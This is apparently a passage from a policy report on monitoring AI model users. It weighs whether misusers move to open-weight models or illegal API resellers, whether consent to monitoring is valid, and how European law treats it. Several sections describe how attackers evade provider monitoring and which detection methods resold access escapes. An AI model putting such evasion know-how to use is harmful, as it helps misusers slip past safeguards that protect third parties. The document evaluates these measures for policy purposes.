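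Later data are less favorable to the mandates. Joshi, Jent and colleagues (2025), in *Racial and Ethnic Differences in the Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Program*, examined 1,340 counties from 2013 to 2020 and linked mandates to 11% more overdose deaths and 15% more opioid deaths. They did not count heroin deaths separately, so their results cannot confirm that people switched to heroin. Fentanyl was also spreading while the number of states with mandates grew from two to 36. States may have passed mandates because deaths were already rising, and an analysis that does not account for this will wrongly attribute that rise to the mandates.

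The 50% increase is therefore uncertain, but there is good reason to think some people switched to heroin. Some of the benefit may also take years to appear in death counts, because a patient who never becomes dependent has no reason to look for heroin later. In Balestra and colleagues' study, prescriptions to new users fell by 23%, compared with 12% for long-term users.

KC and colleagues found no statistically significant switch to heroin in states where fewer people were already dependent on painkillers, heroin was harder to get and treatment was easier to find. The same monitoring rule can therefore have different effects depending on what else people can turn to. This also applies to AI, where the alternatives change every few months.

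### Crimes that do not move

Criminologists have studied displacement for decades because people often object that extra security in one place just sends thieves to another. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit in particular settings. Many of the evaluations checked for more than one kind of displacement, such as to other streets and to other times of day. They found displacement in 26% of the checks and the opposite in 27%, where crime also fell outside the project. In 13 studies that allowed a fuller comparison, the amount of crime that moved to other places was on average smaller than the reduction the project had achieved.

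The balance depends on the type of movement, as figures from their review in Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* show.

| What the offender changes | Checks | Displacement found | Spread of benefits found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

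When researchers looked at other places, they found benefits spreading more often than crime moving. In every other row of the table, displacement was more common. Someone who swaps a monitored AI model for an unmonitored one is mainly changing method, so the encouraging overall figure may not apply to that switch. Even so, researchers found displacement in only about a fifth of the checks on method.

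These percentages measure how often researchers saw signs of displacement but don't measure how much crime moved. Two reviewers judged whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or a spread of benefits, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* advises readers to treat the figures as a general guide. Researchers can also miss displacement if offenders move to another jurisdiction or switch to a crime that victims rarely report, such as internet fraud.

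One of the Center's examples resembles the identity checks that AI companies use. New identification procedures in Sweden greatly reduced cheque fraud, and researchers found no sign that the fraudsters had turned to other likely crimes. The Center attributes such results to how motivated offenders are, what skills they have and which other opportunities are nearby. A casual shoplifter will not cross town because the local supermarket has improved its security, but career criminals and people paying for an addiction are more likely to look for other opportunities.

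AI misuse probably involves both impulsive and committed offenders. Someone who impulsively asks a chatbot for help with a scam may give up after a refusal or a warning. A gang that makes its living from stolen data will spend time learning to run another model. One company's monitoring could also deter misuse of its competitors' models, if people who hear about it assume that those companies monitor their users too.

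### How good the unmonitored models are

For people who leave a closed model for an open-weight one, r depends largely on how far the open model lags behind.

Lawfare describes an independent safety evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese model with freely available weights. The evaluators compared it with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the leading closed models when Kimi 2.5 came out in late January. Opus 4.5 was only about two months older. Kimi 2.5 was competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

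Based on those results, r varies by type of attack. An attacker who wants help with routine steps loses little by switching to an open model and escapes the monitoring, so r could be 1 or higher. An attacker who needs to discover an unknown flaw loses much more by switching, so r could be well below 1. Monitoring could therefore reduce rarer, more sophisticated attacks while doing little about common ones.

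Researchers told Axios that by July 2026, open models were approaching the hacking abilities of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (*AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, 2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, warned that open models could soon match Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber at hacking, according to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*.

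A monitoring scheme that passes the test today can fail it later even if nobody changes it. Suppose 40% of misusers leave. If r is 0.7, total harm falls even if monitoring prevents nothing. If better open models raise r to 1.3, monitoring reduces total harm only if it prevents more than 20% of the harm from those who stay.

### What attackers were using in late 2026

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on defending computer systems, reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Johnson, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, CyberScoop, 2026). Organisations in several sectors had reported attacks that used software that lets AI agents carry out hacking tasks. Security testers originally built this kind of software to check their own defences.

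Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to the wide availability of this software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API is the interface that other software uses to access a model, and illegal resellers sell that access without the provider's permission.

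This is good evidence that attackers use channels with little or no monitoring, but it does not show that monitoring caused them to switch. Some may never have used a closed model. Others may have chosen an open one because it was cheap, as the NCSC's own explanation suggests. AI companies tightened their monitoring between June and September, but the attackers' tools were also becoming easier to get. To estimate e, researchers would need to know what these attackers had used before and why they changed.

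People who buy resold access avoid only some of the monitoring if the reseller passes their requests to a closed model. The provider's software can still check each request, though the provider may not know who sent it. An identity check helps little here because it identifies the account holder, not the reseller's customer. Cross-session detection, which looks for patterns across many requests, has a better chance of showing that a stranger is using the account. The test should therefore count people who buy resold access as partly monitored, and attackers who run an open model on their own machines as unmonitored.

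Some people who misuse AI stay on monitored services. Anthropic analysed 832 of the accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Their owners had used its models at every stage of an attack, from researching a target to doing the final damage. These bans came before the 30-day storage rule of June 2026, so they cannot show how many people left because of that rule.

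Bans also provide no information about people who avoided the service from the start. The law firm Mishcon de Reya warned in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that the most capable attackers may deliberately choose open models or other providers. If so, e is higher when measured by harm than by the number of people. But the firm points out that AI also lets unskilled attackers work at the level of much more capable ones, which raises the value of catching the people who stay, even if most of them are amateurs.

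### Businesses that leave for cheaper models

Lawful businesses also use open-weight models, and not all of them do so to avoid monitoring. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models were cheap, easy to customise and effective. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. A company that switches for those reasons would probably have done so even if AI providers stored no prompts.

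Some customers objected to Anthropic's retention rule, and a few may have acted on their objections. But a bank can move its work to an open model to save money, adapt the model to its needs and keep its data in-house. If it mentions only confidentiality when it cancels its contract, the provider will overestimate the effect of monitoring.

Anthropic could separate these motives by using its sales records to compare businesses that had zero data retention agreements before June with businesses whose prompts it already stored. Both groups could buy the same cheap alternatives, so if spending fell more among those that lost their agreements, the rule would be a likely cause. Jin and Vasserman used similar reasoning in their study of drivers.

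To make this comparison fairly, Anthropic would have to check that the two groups were spending at similar rates before June, since businesses with zero data retention agreements tend to handle more confidential work. It would also have to leave out the weeks when Fable 5 was offline and account for the customers it later exempted from the rule.

Businesses that move to open models for reasons unrelated to monitoring can still make displacement easier. As more of them do, more companies will offer to host these models, and more people will learn to run them. Attackers can then use those services and skills. Lawful demand may therefore increase both e and r, although the businesses themselves do no harm.

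The House chairs recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and supporting American open models. The ban might protect government systems from flaws hidden in the Chinese models, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading one. A better American open model would be just as hard to monitor.

### Staff who use unapproved AI tools

Employees can also leave a monitored channel without meaning any harm. If a company provides an approved AI tool and records what staff type into it, some will use a personal account instead, which the AI company can still monitor but the employer cannot. Staff may do this to save time or to keep early drafts from their manager, much as Bernstein's factory workers hid their shortcuts.

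The harm in this case comes mostly from carelessness, such as pasting a client's details into a chatbot, and moving to a personal account can make it worse. An employer can negotiate limits on storage for its approved tool and use its own logs to investigate mistakes. On a personal account, the AI company keeps the conversation under consumer terms, and the employer may never learn of the disclosure. Oliveira and colleagues found that some consumer services also passed parts of conversations to outside trackers. If 15% of careless disclosures moved to personal accounts and each did three times as much harm there, monitoring would have to prevent more than 35% of the harm from the rest to reduce the total.

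A survey that only counts how many people use unapproved AI tools cannot show how many switched to them because of monitoring. Some employees have no approved tool, and others prefer a different model. A more useful survey would ask staff what they used before their employer began monitoring and why they changed. It would also compare them with staff at similar companies that do not monitor. The survey would have to be anonymous, and it would probably still undercount people who feared getting into trouble.

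Employers can reduce this displacement by approving a tool as good as the ones staff use at home and by promising that managers will not read ordinary prompts. In the opioid studies, people were less likely to turn to heroin where treatment was easier to get. Similarly, employees with a good approved tool have less reason to use an unapproved one.

Blocking personal accounts on work computers may help protect especially sensitive data. But it does little to prevent disclosures from an employee's own phone, and it could move a disclosure from a computer the company can examine to a device it cannot.

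### Whether to close the exits

Governments can try to stop displacement by restricting the channels people move to. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) considers this approach for age checks, where some lawmakers have discussed banning VPNs. Many employees need a VPN to connect to their company's systems. A ban on VPNs or Tor would also take privacy from people who aren't trying to avoid an age check. The report concludes that such restrictions would severely limit people's rights to information and anonymity.

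A ban on open-weight models would have similar drawbacks. It would hurt businesses that use them to save money or keep data in-house, and researchers who need to examine how a model works. It could not remove copies people had already downloaded, and a developer in another country could keep releasing new ones. A government might still reasonably restrict the release of a model with an exceptional ability to cause harm, since nobody can withdraw it afterwards. That decision should depend on what the model can do, because a general ban would block many harmless models to make a few companies' monitoring more effective.

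Better defences reduce harm whether attackers stay on monitored models or move to open ones. The NCSC noted that none of the weaknesses in the recent attacks were new. If a company fixes a known flaw in its software, an attacker cannot exploit it with either kind of model. Monitoring reduces harm overall only if its benefits outweigh the harm from attackers moving to unmonitored channels.

AI companies can also limit monitoring to models that have no close substitute. Someone who leaves such a model gives up abilities they cannot get elsewhere, which keeps r low. Anthropic's retention rule partly follows this logic, because it exempts the company's older models. But the rule has no provision for open models catching up with a model it covers. Once that happens, a determined attacker can get the same help unmonitored, while law firms and hospitals must still accept storage of their prompts.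 The company should review the requirement whenever a comparable open model appears, and drop it for the covered model unless it can show that monitoring still prevents enough harm among the remaining users.

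## Whether consent counts when refusal means losing access

Businesses that keep using a monitored AI model have signed a contract that allows the monitoring, and consumers have clicked a button to agree to it. Consent usually matters a great deal, since a surgeon who operates without it may commit an assault. But people often accept monitoring because they would otherwise lose a job, an account or the best model available. Philosophers disagree about when this kind of pressure makes consent worthless, and European regulators have had to decide whether it does in particular cases.

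### Offers, threats and baselines

A robber who demands money at gunpoint makes a threat, and an employer who promises wages for work makes an offer. A threat would leave someone worse off if they refuse, while an offer would leave them better off if they accept. Philosophers call the situation used for this comparison the baseline. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* traces the recent interest in baselines to a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. Many philosophers hold that only threats can coerce, so the choice of baseline often decides whether they regard an agreement as free.

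Anthropic's June 2026 storage rule could be an offer or a threat, depending on the baseline. Before Fable 5 came out, a business with a zero data retention agreement could use Anthropic's older models without storage. Afterwards it could still do that, and could also buy a better model on new terms, so it gained an option. But a business that had counted on getting new models on the old terms was worse off than it had expected to be.

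*Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, explains why the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distrusted baselines that depend on what people expect. A merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than before but only makes them a poorer offer. By that reasoning, Anthropic also made its customers a poorer offer.

Expectations can also be too low. Nozick imagined an owner who beats a slave every day and proposes to skip a beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with the slave's ordinary day, but Nozick thought the right comparison here was with how the owner ought to behave, which makes the proposal a threat.

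Alan Wertheimer developed this moral baseline in the 1987 book *Coercion*. In his theory, a proposal is coercive if the person making it would wrong the other person for refusing, and the other person has no acceptable alternative to agreeing. A patient with gangrene may have no acceptable alternative to an amputation, but the surgeon who proposes it wrongs nobody, so the patient's consent is valid. A lack of alternatives therefore doesn't invalidate consent by itself.

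An employer that introduces screen recording is a harder case. For a job applicant who dislikes being recorded, the policy is an unattractive offer. For an employee of ten years, it is a threat if they are entitled to keep the job on its existing terms, and an offer if the employer may change the terms at will. Which is true depends on employment law and on what employers owe their staff, so the theory alone cannot settle it.

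Philosophers disagree about what belongs in a moral baseline. Nozick based it on people's existing rights, but Zimmerman's *Coercive Wage Offers* notes that others would also consider what produces the most benefit overall. According to *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer accepted that different baselines can be useful, depending on the question. A judge deciding whether to enforce a contract might use a different baseline from a regulator deciding whether a company treated its users fairly.

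Another approach is to consider how much power the proposer has. An insurer could use the same consent form for a telematics device whether it had many competitors or none, but only an insurer with none could force nearly everyone to sign.

### Why separate choices give people little control

Even someone with plenty of alternatives may be unable to choose well among them. The usual legal approach to privacy gives people rights over their data, then treats their consent as permission for almost any use of it. The law professor Daniel Solove calls this approach "privacy self-management" and argues in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) that such consent is often not meaningful.

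One obstacle is the number of decisions. Suppose someone uses 100 online services, each revises its terms twice a year, and each revision takes 15 minutes to read. Reading them all would take 50 hours a year. According to Public Citizen's *Dan Solove takes on the privacy paradox*, Solove considers it perfectly rational for people to fail at this task.

Another obstacle is that privacy losses accumulate. A question to a chatbot about nausea, a pharmacy purchase and a clinic visit each reveal little, but together they may reveal a pregnancy. Each request for consent covers only one of these disclosures, and the person cannot know which others a company will combine it with.

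A large bank buying an AI service is a hard case for Solove's argument, because it has lawyers to read the contract and the decision is important enough to justify their time. American banks also helped design the alternative to Anthropic's storage rule. A driver who has seen a forecast of the discount is another hard case, since the driver is making an informed choice about a single device. The argument is much stronger against treating a consumer's click as permission.

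Preventing people from making bad deals also has a drawback, which Solove calls the consent dilemma. A ban on telematics would protect drivers who misunderstand it but take the discount away from drivers who understand telematics and want it.

In *Murky Consent*, Solove (2023) proposes a compromise in which the law would accept doubtful consent but let it authorise only limited use of the data, and would give the organisation duties to prevent harm. A chatbot user's click might then allow software to check conversations for planned attacks, but not allow the company to sell those conversations, whatever its terms said. This would preserve some choice without assuming that the user had considered every possible use.

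### When information leaves its setting

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that each social setting has norms about who may pass on what information, about whom, to whom and on what terms. A doctor may tell a specialist about a patient's drinking, but telling the patient's employer would violate the norms of medicine even if a hospital form mentioned the possibility. General Motors similarly took data that drivers had provided for safety advice and sold it for use in setting insurance prices.

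Nissenbaum's theory also applies to people who never had a choice. When an agent searches an office manager's email and finds a message about a colleague's sick leave, the manager cannot consent for the colleague. Nissenbaum asks whether people who send such messages would accept where this one has gone.

This theory is hard to apply to chatbots because their norms are not yet settled. A user who describes violent thoughts may treat the chatbot as a diary or a therapist. People who write in a diary do not expect their words to be reported to the police, but in many places a therapist may break confidence to protect someone from a serious threat. OpenAI's practice of reporting imminent threats resembles a therapist's, though the company does not owe its users a therapist's other duties.

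A settled norm can also be unfair, as it would be if most employers took screenshots of their workers' computers every ten minutes. Nissenbaum therefore also asks whether a practice serves the purposes of its setting. Frequent screenshots would do badly by that standard, since research finds that monitoring adds stress without clearly improving performance.

### What European law counts as free consent

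The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Under Article 7(4), anyone judging whether consent was free must take "utmost account" of whether people had to accept unnecessary data use to get the service. For example, a photo-editing app needs access to a user's photos, but not to the user's location for advertising. If the app works only for users who agree to share their location for advertising, regulators will presume that they did not agree freely, and the company will find it very hard to prove otherwise.

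Hanff (2026), who writes a privacy blog, reports in *I told them forced consent was unlawful* that Norway's data protection authority recently fined the retailer Elkjøp 20 million kroner (about €1.8 million) over forced consent in its loyalty club. Hanff also reports telling the company five years earlier that the practice was unlawful.

The law still allows some incentives. A shop may offer tailored discounts to customers who agree to share their shopping preferences, and stop when they withdraw consent, because they lose only the extra benefit. A modest telematics discount is similar. A large surcharge for refusing would be harder to defend, particularly since drivers must have liability insurance.

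Regulators are most sceptical about consent from employees. The Article 29 Working Party, a body of European privacy regulators, concluded in its *Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work* (2017) that employees can seldom give, refuse or withdraw consent freely, because they depend on the employer. An employer should therefore rely on consent only if refusing would have no adverse consequences. A film crew visiting an office could meet this condition if staff who did not want to appear got equivalent desks elsewhere that day. The Working Party added that an employee who leaves a device's default settings unchanged has not consented to the tracking those settings allow.

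The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the Working Party, faced a similar question about "consent or pay". Under this model, a user either agrees to tracking for advertising or pays for a version without it. In the EDPB's *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent in the Context of Consent or Pay* (2024), the Board concluded that large online platforms will usually not obtain valid consent if they offer only those two options. It set out four things to check:

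- whether people suffer harm by refusing, including a fee high enough to push them into agreeing
- whether the company has much more power than the user, for example because the user's friends are all on the platform
- whether the service depends on consent to data use it does not need
- whether people can accept one purpose and refuse another.

The company has to satisfy all these conditions. The Board did not require platforms to be free, but it gave particular weight to whether they offer a free version with less intrusive advertising. It also warned that people may suffer more if a company introduces the choice after they have used the service for years, because they could lose their contacts and the material they created. An AI service that stores a user's projects and past conversations could create the same kind of dependence.

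Under the Board's opinion, the alternative must come from the same company and be equivalent, apart from differences that are unavoidable with less data. The Board was writing about advertising on large platforms, so its opinion does not decide any AI company's case. But if regulators applied the same reasoning to AI monitoring, a competitor's unmonitored model would not make consent freely given. An older, weaker model from the same company would not either, unless the company needed the monitoring to offer the newer one safely.

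### The case against Meta

The best-known test of consent or pay involved Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. *Users still stuck in the mud* (2026), by BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, recounts that in November 2023 Meta asked European users to accept fully personalised advertising or pay a monthly subscription. A year later Meta added a free option with less personalised ads, but it interrupted users with ad breaks.

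The European Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets rules for the largest platforms (Munch, 2025, *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA*). The finding of non-compliance covered only March to November 2024, when users had the two original choices (SCL, *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act*).

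Barczentewicz explains in *How will the EU DMA “pay or consent” decision impact Meta’s business?* that the Commission applied two separate requirements in its decision. Users had to give valid consent under the GDPR, and they also had to have a specific choice of a less personalised but equivalent service. Because Meta offered a free service with full tracking, it could not charge for the version with less tracking. Barczentewicz criticises the Commission for ignoring small businesses that rely on personalised advertising to find customers.

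Meta appealed. Its vice president for legal affairs, Lamb (2025), argued in *Why the Commission's Decision Undermines the Goals of the DMA* that the EU's highest court had already accepted a choice between a subscription and a free service with personalised ads. The court's 2023 judgment gives Meta some support because it allows a fee for an alternative. But the fee must be appropriate and charged only "if necessary", so Meta has more to prove than Lamb's summary suggests. Meta also challenged the EDPB's opinion, but the court's order in *Meta Platforms Ireland Ltd v European Data Protection Board* (2025) rejected that case mainly because such opinions cannot be challenged, without endorsing the Board's reasoning.

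In December 2025 Meta agreed to let users choose between sharing all their data for fully personalised ads and sharing less, according to the European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025). The new screens appeared the following month. BEUC accepts that they are an improvement, partly because Meta removed a message telling users they were "all set" before they had reached the less personalised option. But users still first see the choice between paying and accepting ads. BEUC also objects that Meta probably selects personalised ads by default for most people, and that ad breaks make the less personalised option needlessly worse.

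BEUC campaigns for consumers, and the Commission may judge the new screens more favourably, but BEUC's point about ad breaks would still be useful in AI. Suppose an AI company offers an unmonitored version of a model that refuses more questions about hacking, because the company could not detect an attack spread over several conversations. If the company also made the unmonitored version slower, the slowdown would not follow from the lack of monitoring and would only penalise people for refusing to be monitored.

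The law may change again. Rijo (2026) reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that EU governments had agreed a negotiating position in October. Under that position, websites would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking for cookie consent again, and some advertising measurement would no longer require consent. The European Parliament had not yet adopted a position.

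### Monitoring without consent

Much monitoring does not legally rely on consent. The GDPR gives six legal grounds for using personal data, including consent, performance of a contract, legal obligation and legitimate interests. An employer uses a worker's bank details to pay wages due under a contract, and reports the worker's income to the tax office because the law requires it. A bank that must check a customer's identity does not need the customer's consent, although the customer can choose not to open an account.

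Legitimate interests are the most flexible of these grounds. A company can rely on them if it has a lawful purpose, the data use is necessary for that purpose, and people's rights do not outweigh the company's interest. In EDPB (2026), a report on a public consultation, the Board noted support for its view that online platforms may sometimes rely on this ground to look voluntarily for illegal content. An AI company could make a similar argument about detecting cyberattacks. Its users could object, but they could not veto the monitoring as they could if it required their consent.

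Asking for consent in these cases can mislead people. An employee who signs a monitoring form may think refusal is possible when the employer intends to monitor everyone anyway. The employer would be more honest if it told employees about the monitoring, named the legal ground and explained how to challenge it.

In the Working Party's view, an employer relying on legitimate interests should use the least intrusive method that works and aim it at a specific risk. It could exclude break rooms and personal files, or sample instead of recording continuously. The Working Party also warned employers against using security systems to check how hard people work. An employer that receives alerts about misused AI agents could easily be tempted to use them this way.

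### Six tests

These arguments suggest six questions about any form of monitored access, whatever its legal ground:

1. Does the person have a real alternative? It should be close enough to the monitored service that refusing is a reasonable choice.
2. Do they understand what the organisation records and what it may do with the record?
3. Does the organisation use the record only for a limited purpose that fits the setting?
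4. Can they withdraw as easily as they agreed, without losing more than the benefit they received in return?
5. Are the consequences fair in proportion to the evidence, and can someone appeal against them?
6. Does the arrangement respect people who never agreed to it, both those who appear in the records and those whom monitoring might protect?

The table applies these questions to a typical telematics discount, ordinary workplace monitoring, the know-your-customer (KYC) checks proposed for large customers of cloud providers, and two kinds of AI service.

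| | Telematics | Employment | Compute KYC | Consumer AI | Enterprise AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real alternative? | Yes: ordinary insurance | Rarely: refusal may cost the job | Little: all providers would apply the check | Partly: other services exist, but may also store conversations | Partly: older models, competitors or customer custody |
| Understanding? | Mostly: a forecast, but no formula | Often poor: many workers do not know what employers collect | Good: published rules and expert customers | Poor: few users know about hidden trackers or human review | Good: lawyers and security staff examine the terms |
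| Limited purpose? | Yes in the insurer's programme, no at General Motors | Varies: security data can become performance data | Mostly: identity and computing use, not code | Varies: some services also use conversations for advertising | Mostly: detecting misuse and faulty agents |
| Withdrawal? | Partly: free at first, then a surcharge | No, unless the worker leaves | No, while use stays above the threshold | Partly: users can leave, but staff may already have read a conversation | Partly: use can stop, but flagged records may remain |
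| Fair consequences and appeal? | Mostly: the price changes are usually small | Varies: pay or dismissal may be at stake | Uncertain: loss of service or a report to government | Partly: users can appeal a ban, but cannot undo a police visit | Partly: an appeal may require disclosing a client's documents |
| Regard for third parties? | Weak: the device may record other drivers | Weak: recordings may include customers and visitors | Mixed: may protect the public, but reveals owners' and staff's details | Mixed: may protect victims, but stores facts about friends and family | Weak for staff and clients, though it may protect outsiders |

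A serious failure on one of the six tests can make a monitoring scheme unacceptable even if it passes most of the others. General Motors gave drivers a useful safety feature, but it sold their data without telling them. This failed the tests of understanding and purpose so badly that a fair price for the data would not have made the sales acceptable. In employment, a signature is weak evidence of consent because workers lack an alternative, so the monitoring needs another justification.

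Consent is stronger in enterprise AI than in consumer AI mainly because businesses can understand and negotiate the terms. But they negotiate on behalf of employees and clients whose data they hold, so even good alternatives for the business do not make up for weak consent from those third parties.

### Protecting people outside the agreement

Supporters of monitoring can reply that the user's consent is the wrong thing to ask about, because people can give up their own privacy but not somebody else's safety. A hospital, for example, never agreed to risk a break-in to its computers so that an attacker using an AI agent could have privacy. Similarly, a bank can insist on checking where money came from even if the customer would rather not say.

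This is a strong argument, and it explains why one person's refusal should not always decide the matter. It also makes the lack of alternatives less troubling. If every provider of a dangerous service had to run the same check, customers could not avoid it by switching providers, and that would be part of the protection for outsiders. A company that customers could persuade to drop its checks would give outsiders very little protection.

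Monitoring for safety is fair only if the company can show that it is necessary, meaning that a less intrusive method would not work nearly as well. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), a platform may use personal data to meet its legal duty to protect minors, but it has to demonstrate that the use is necessary and proportionate. A platform can keep children away from harmful material without identifying every visitor, and the Board advises against age checks that identify a user unambiguously or permanently store the user's age on the basis of this duty alone.

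By the same reasoning, Anthropic's move to customer custody suggests it may not have needed to hold large businesses' prompts itself, unless the new system misses attacks the old one would have caught. A company that claims its monitoring is necessary should be able to compare it with the alternatives.

Proportion concerns how much privacy users lose for each further gain in safety. Suppose one monitoring system stops 90 out of 100 planned attacks and has staff read 200 conversations, while a broader system stops 92 and has staff read 20,000. A company that chooses the broader system has to justify reading 19,800 extra conversations to stop two extra attacks. That could be reasonable if either attack might kill many people, and unreasonable if both are attempts at minor fraud. These numbers are invented, and an AI company would need to measure its own before arguing that broader monitoring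 is justified.

The rules also have to be public. Banks' main duties come from legislation that customers can read and voters can change, whereas an AI company writes most of its monitoring rules itself. A government can also fail to explain its decisions, as it did with the order that led to the June 2026 suspension. An AI company can explain which harms it looks for, who reads a flagged conversation and when it contacts the police without revealing exactly what triggers an alert, which would help attackers.

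Independent inspectors also need to check whether the company follows its rules and whether the monitoring works. They could plant simulated attacks to see how many the system finds, and review a sample of bans and police reports to estimate how many were wrong. Banking is only a partial model for this, because regulators check that banks report suspicious payments but cannot easily show how much crime the reporting prevents.

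Private companies can object that they are free to choose their customers and don't have to justify themselves as a government does. This objection is reasonable for a small AI company with many competitors. It is much weaker when businesses need a company's model to compete, or when a few large companies all impose the same terms, because a person who loses access then loses something close to a public service.

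### Consent by groups

People with little power alone may have more if they negotiate together. Article 88 of the GDPR allows EU countries to set specific rules for employees' data, including on workplace monitoring, by law or through collective agreements. These agreements must protect workers' dignity and fundamental rights. A union may be able to refuse a monitoring system that an individual employee could not, because an employer can replace one worker more easily than its whole staff.

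Some countries give the power to refuse monitoring to works councils, which employees elect to represent them within a company. In Germany, an employer generally needs the works council's agreement before introducing technology that monitors workers' behaviour or performance, so it has to explain the system to people who can reject it. If the two sides cannot agree, an arbitration body can decide.

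Negotiating as a group also reduces the burden that Solove describes. If 5,000 employees each spent two hours studying a monitoring policy, they would spend 10,000 hours in total. Three representatives could instead spend 40 hours each, or 120 in total, and hire an expert to help.

In the unravelling that Peppet described, every driver may accept a device freely, but together they leave others unable to refuse without a heavy penalty. A collective rule can prevent this by forbidding insurers or employers to penalise refusal.

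Majorities can agree to things that hurt a minority. Most staff at a company might accept software that reads the messages they send to an AI agent, while an employee with a medical condition has much more to lose. Employee representatives may also accept monitoring in return for higher pay, which benefits everyone but leaves the harm to privacy with a few. A works agreement should therefore leave individuals a right to object, and it cannot replace the GDPR's general protections.

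Customers have organised too, with uneven results. Large businesses, which can threaten to take their spending elsewhere, got Anthropic to offer an alternative to its storage rule. Consumers have had to rely on organisations such as BEUC, which usually have to persuade a regulator to act. BEUC and 19 of its members complained about Meta in November 2023, and the consumer authorities' joint action was still unfinished in early 2026.

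AI companies could make it easier for consumers to bargain by consulting elected user panels before changing how long they keep conversations or when staff can read them. A panel would need access to figures on false alarms and the right to publish its objections. Otherwise, the company could use it mainly for publicity. A panel also could not speak for everyone the monitoring affects. Similarly, a works council can forbid managers from using AI misuse alerts in performance reviews, but the clients and patients whose details appear in employees' prompts do not elect its members.
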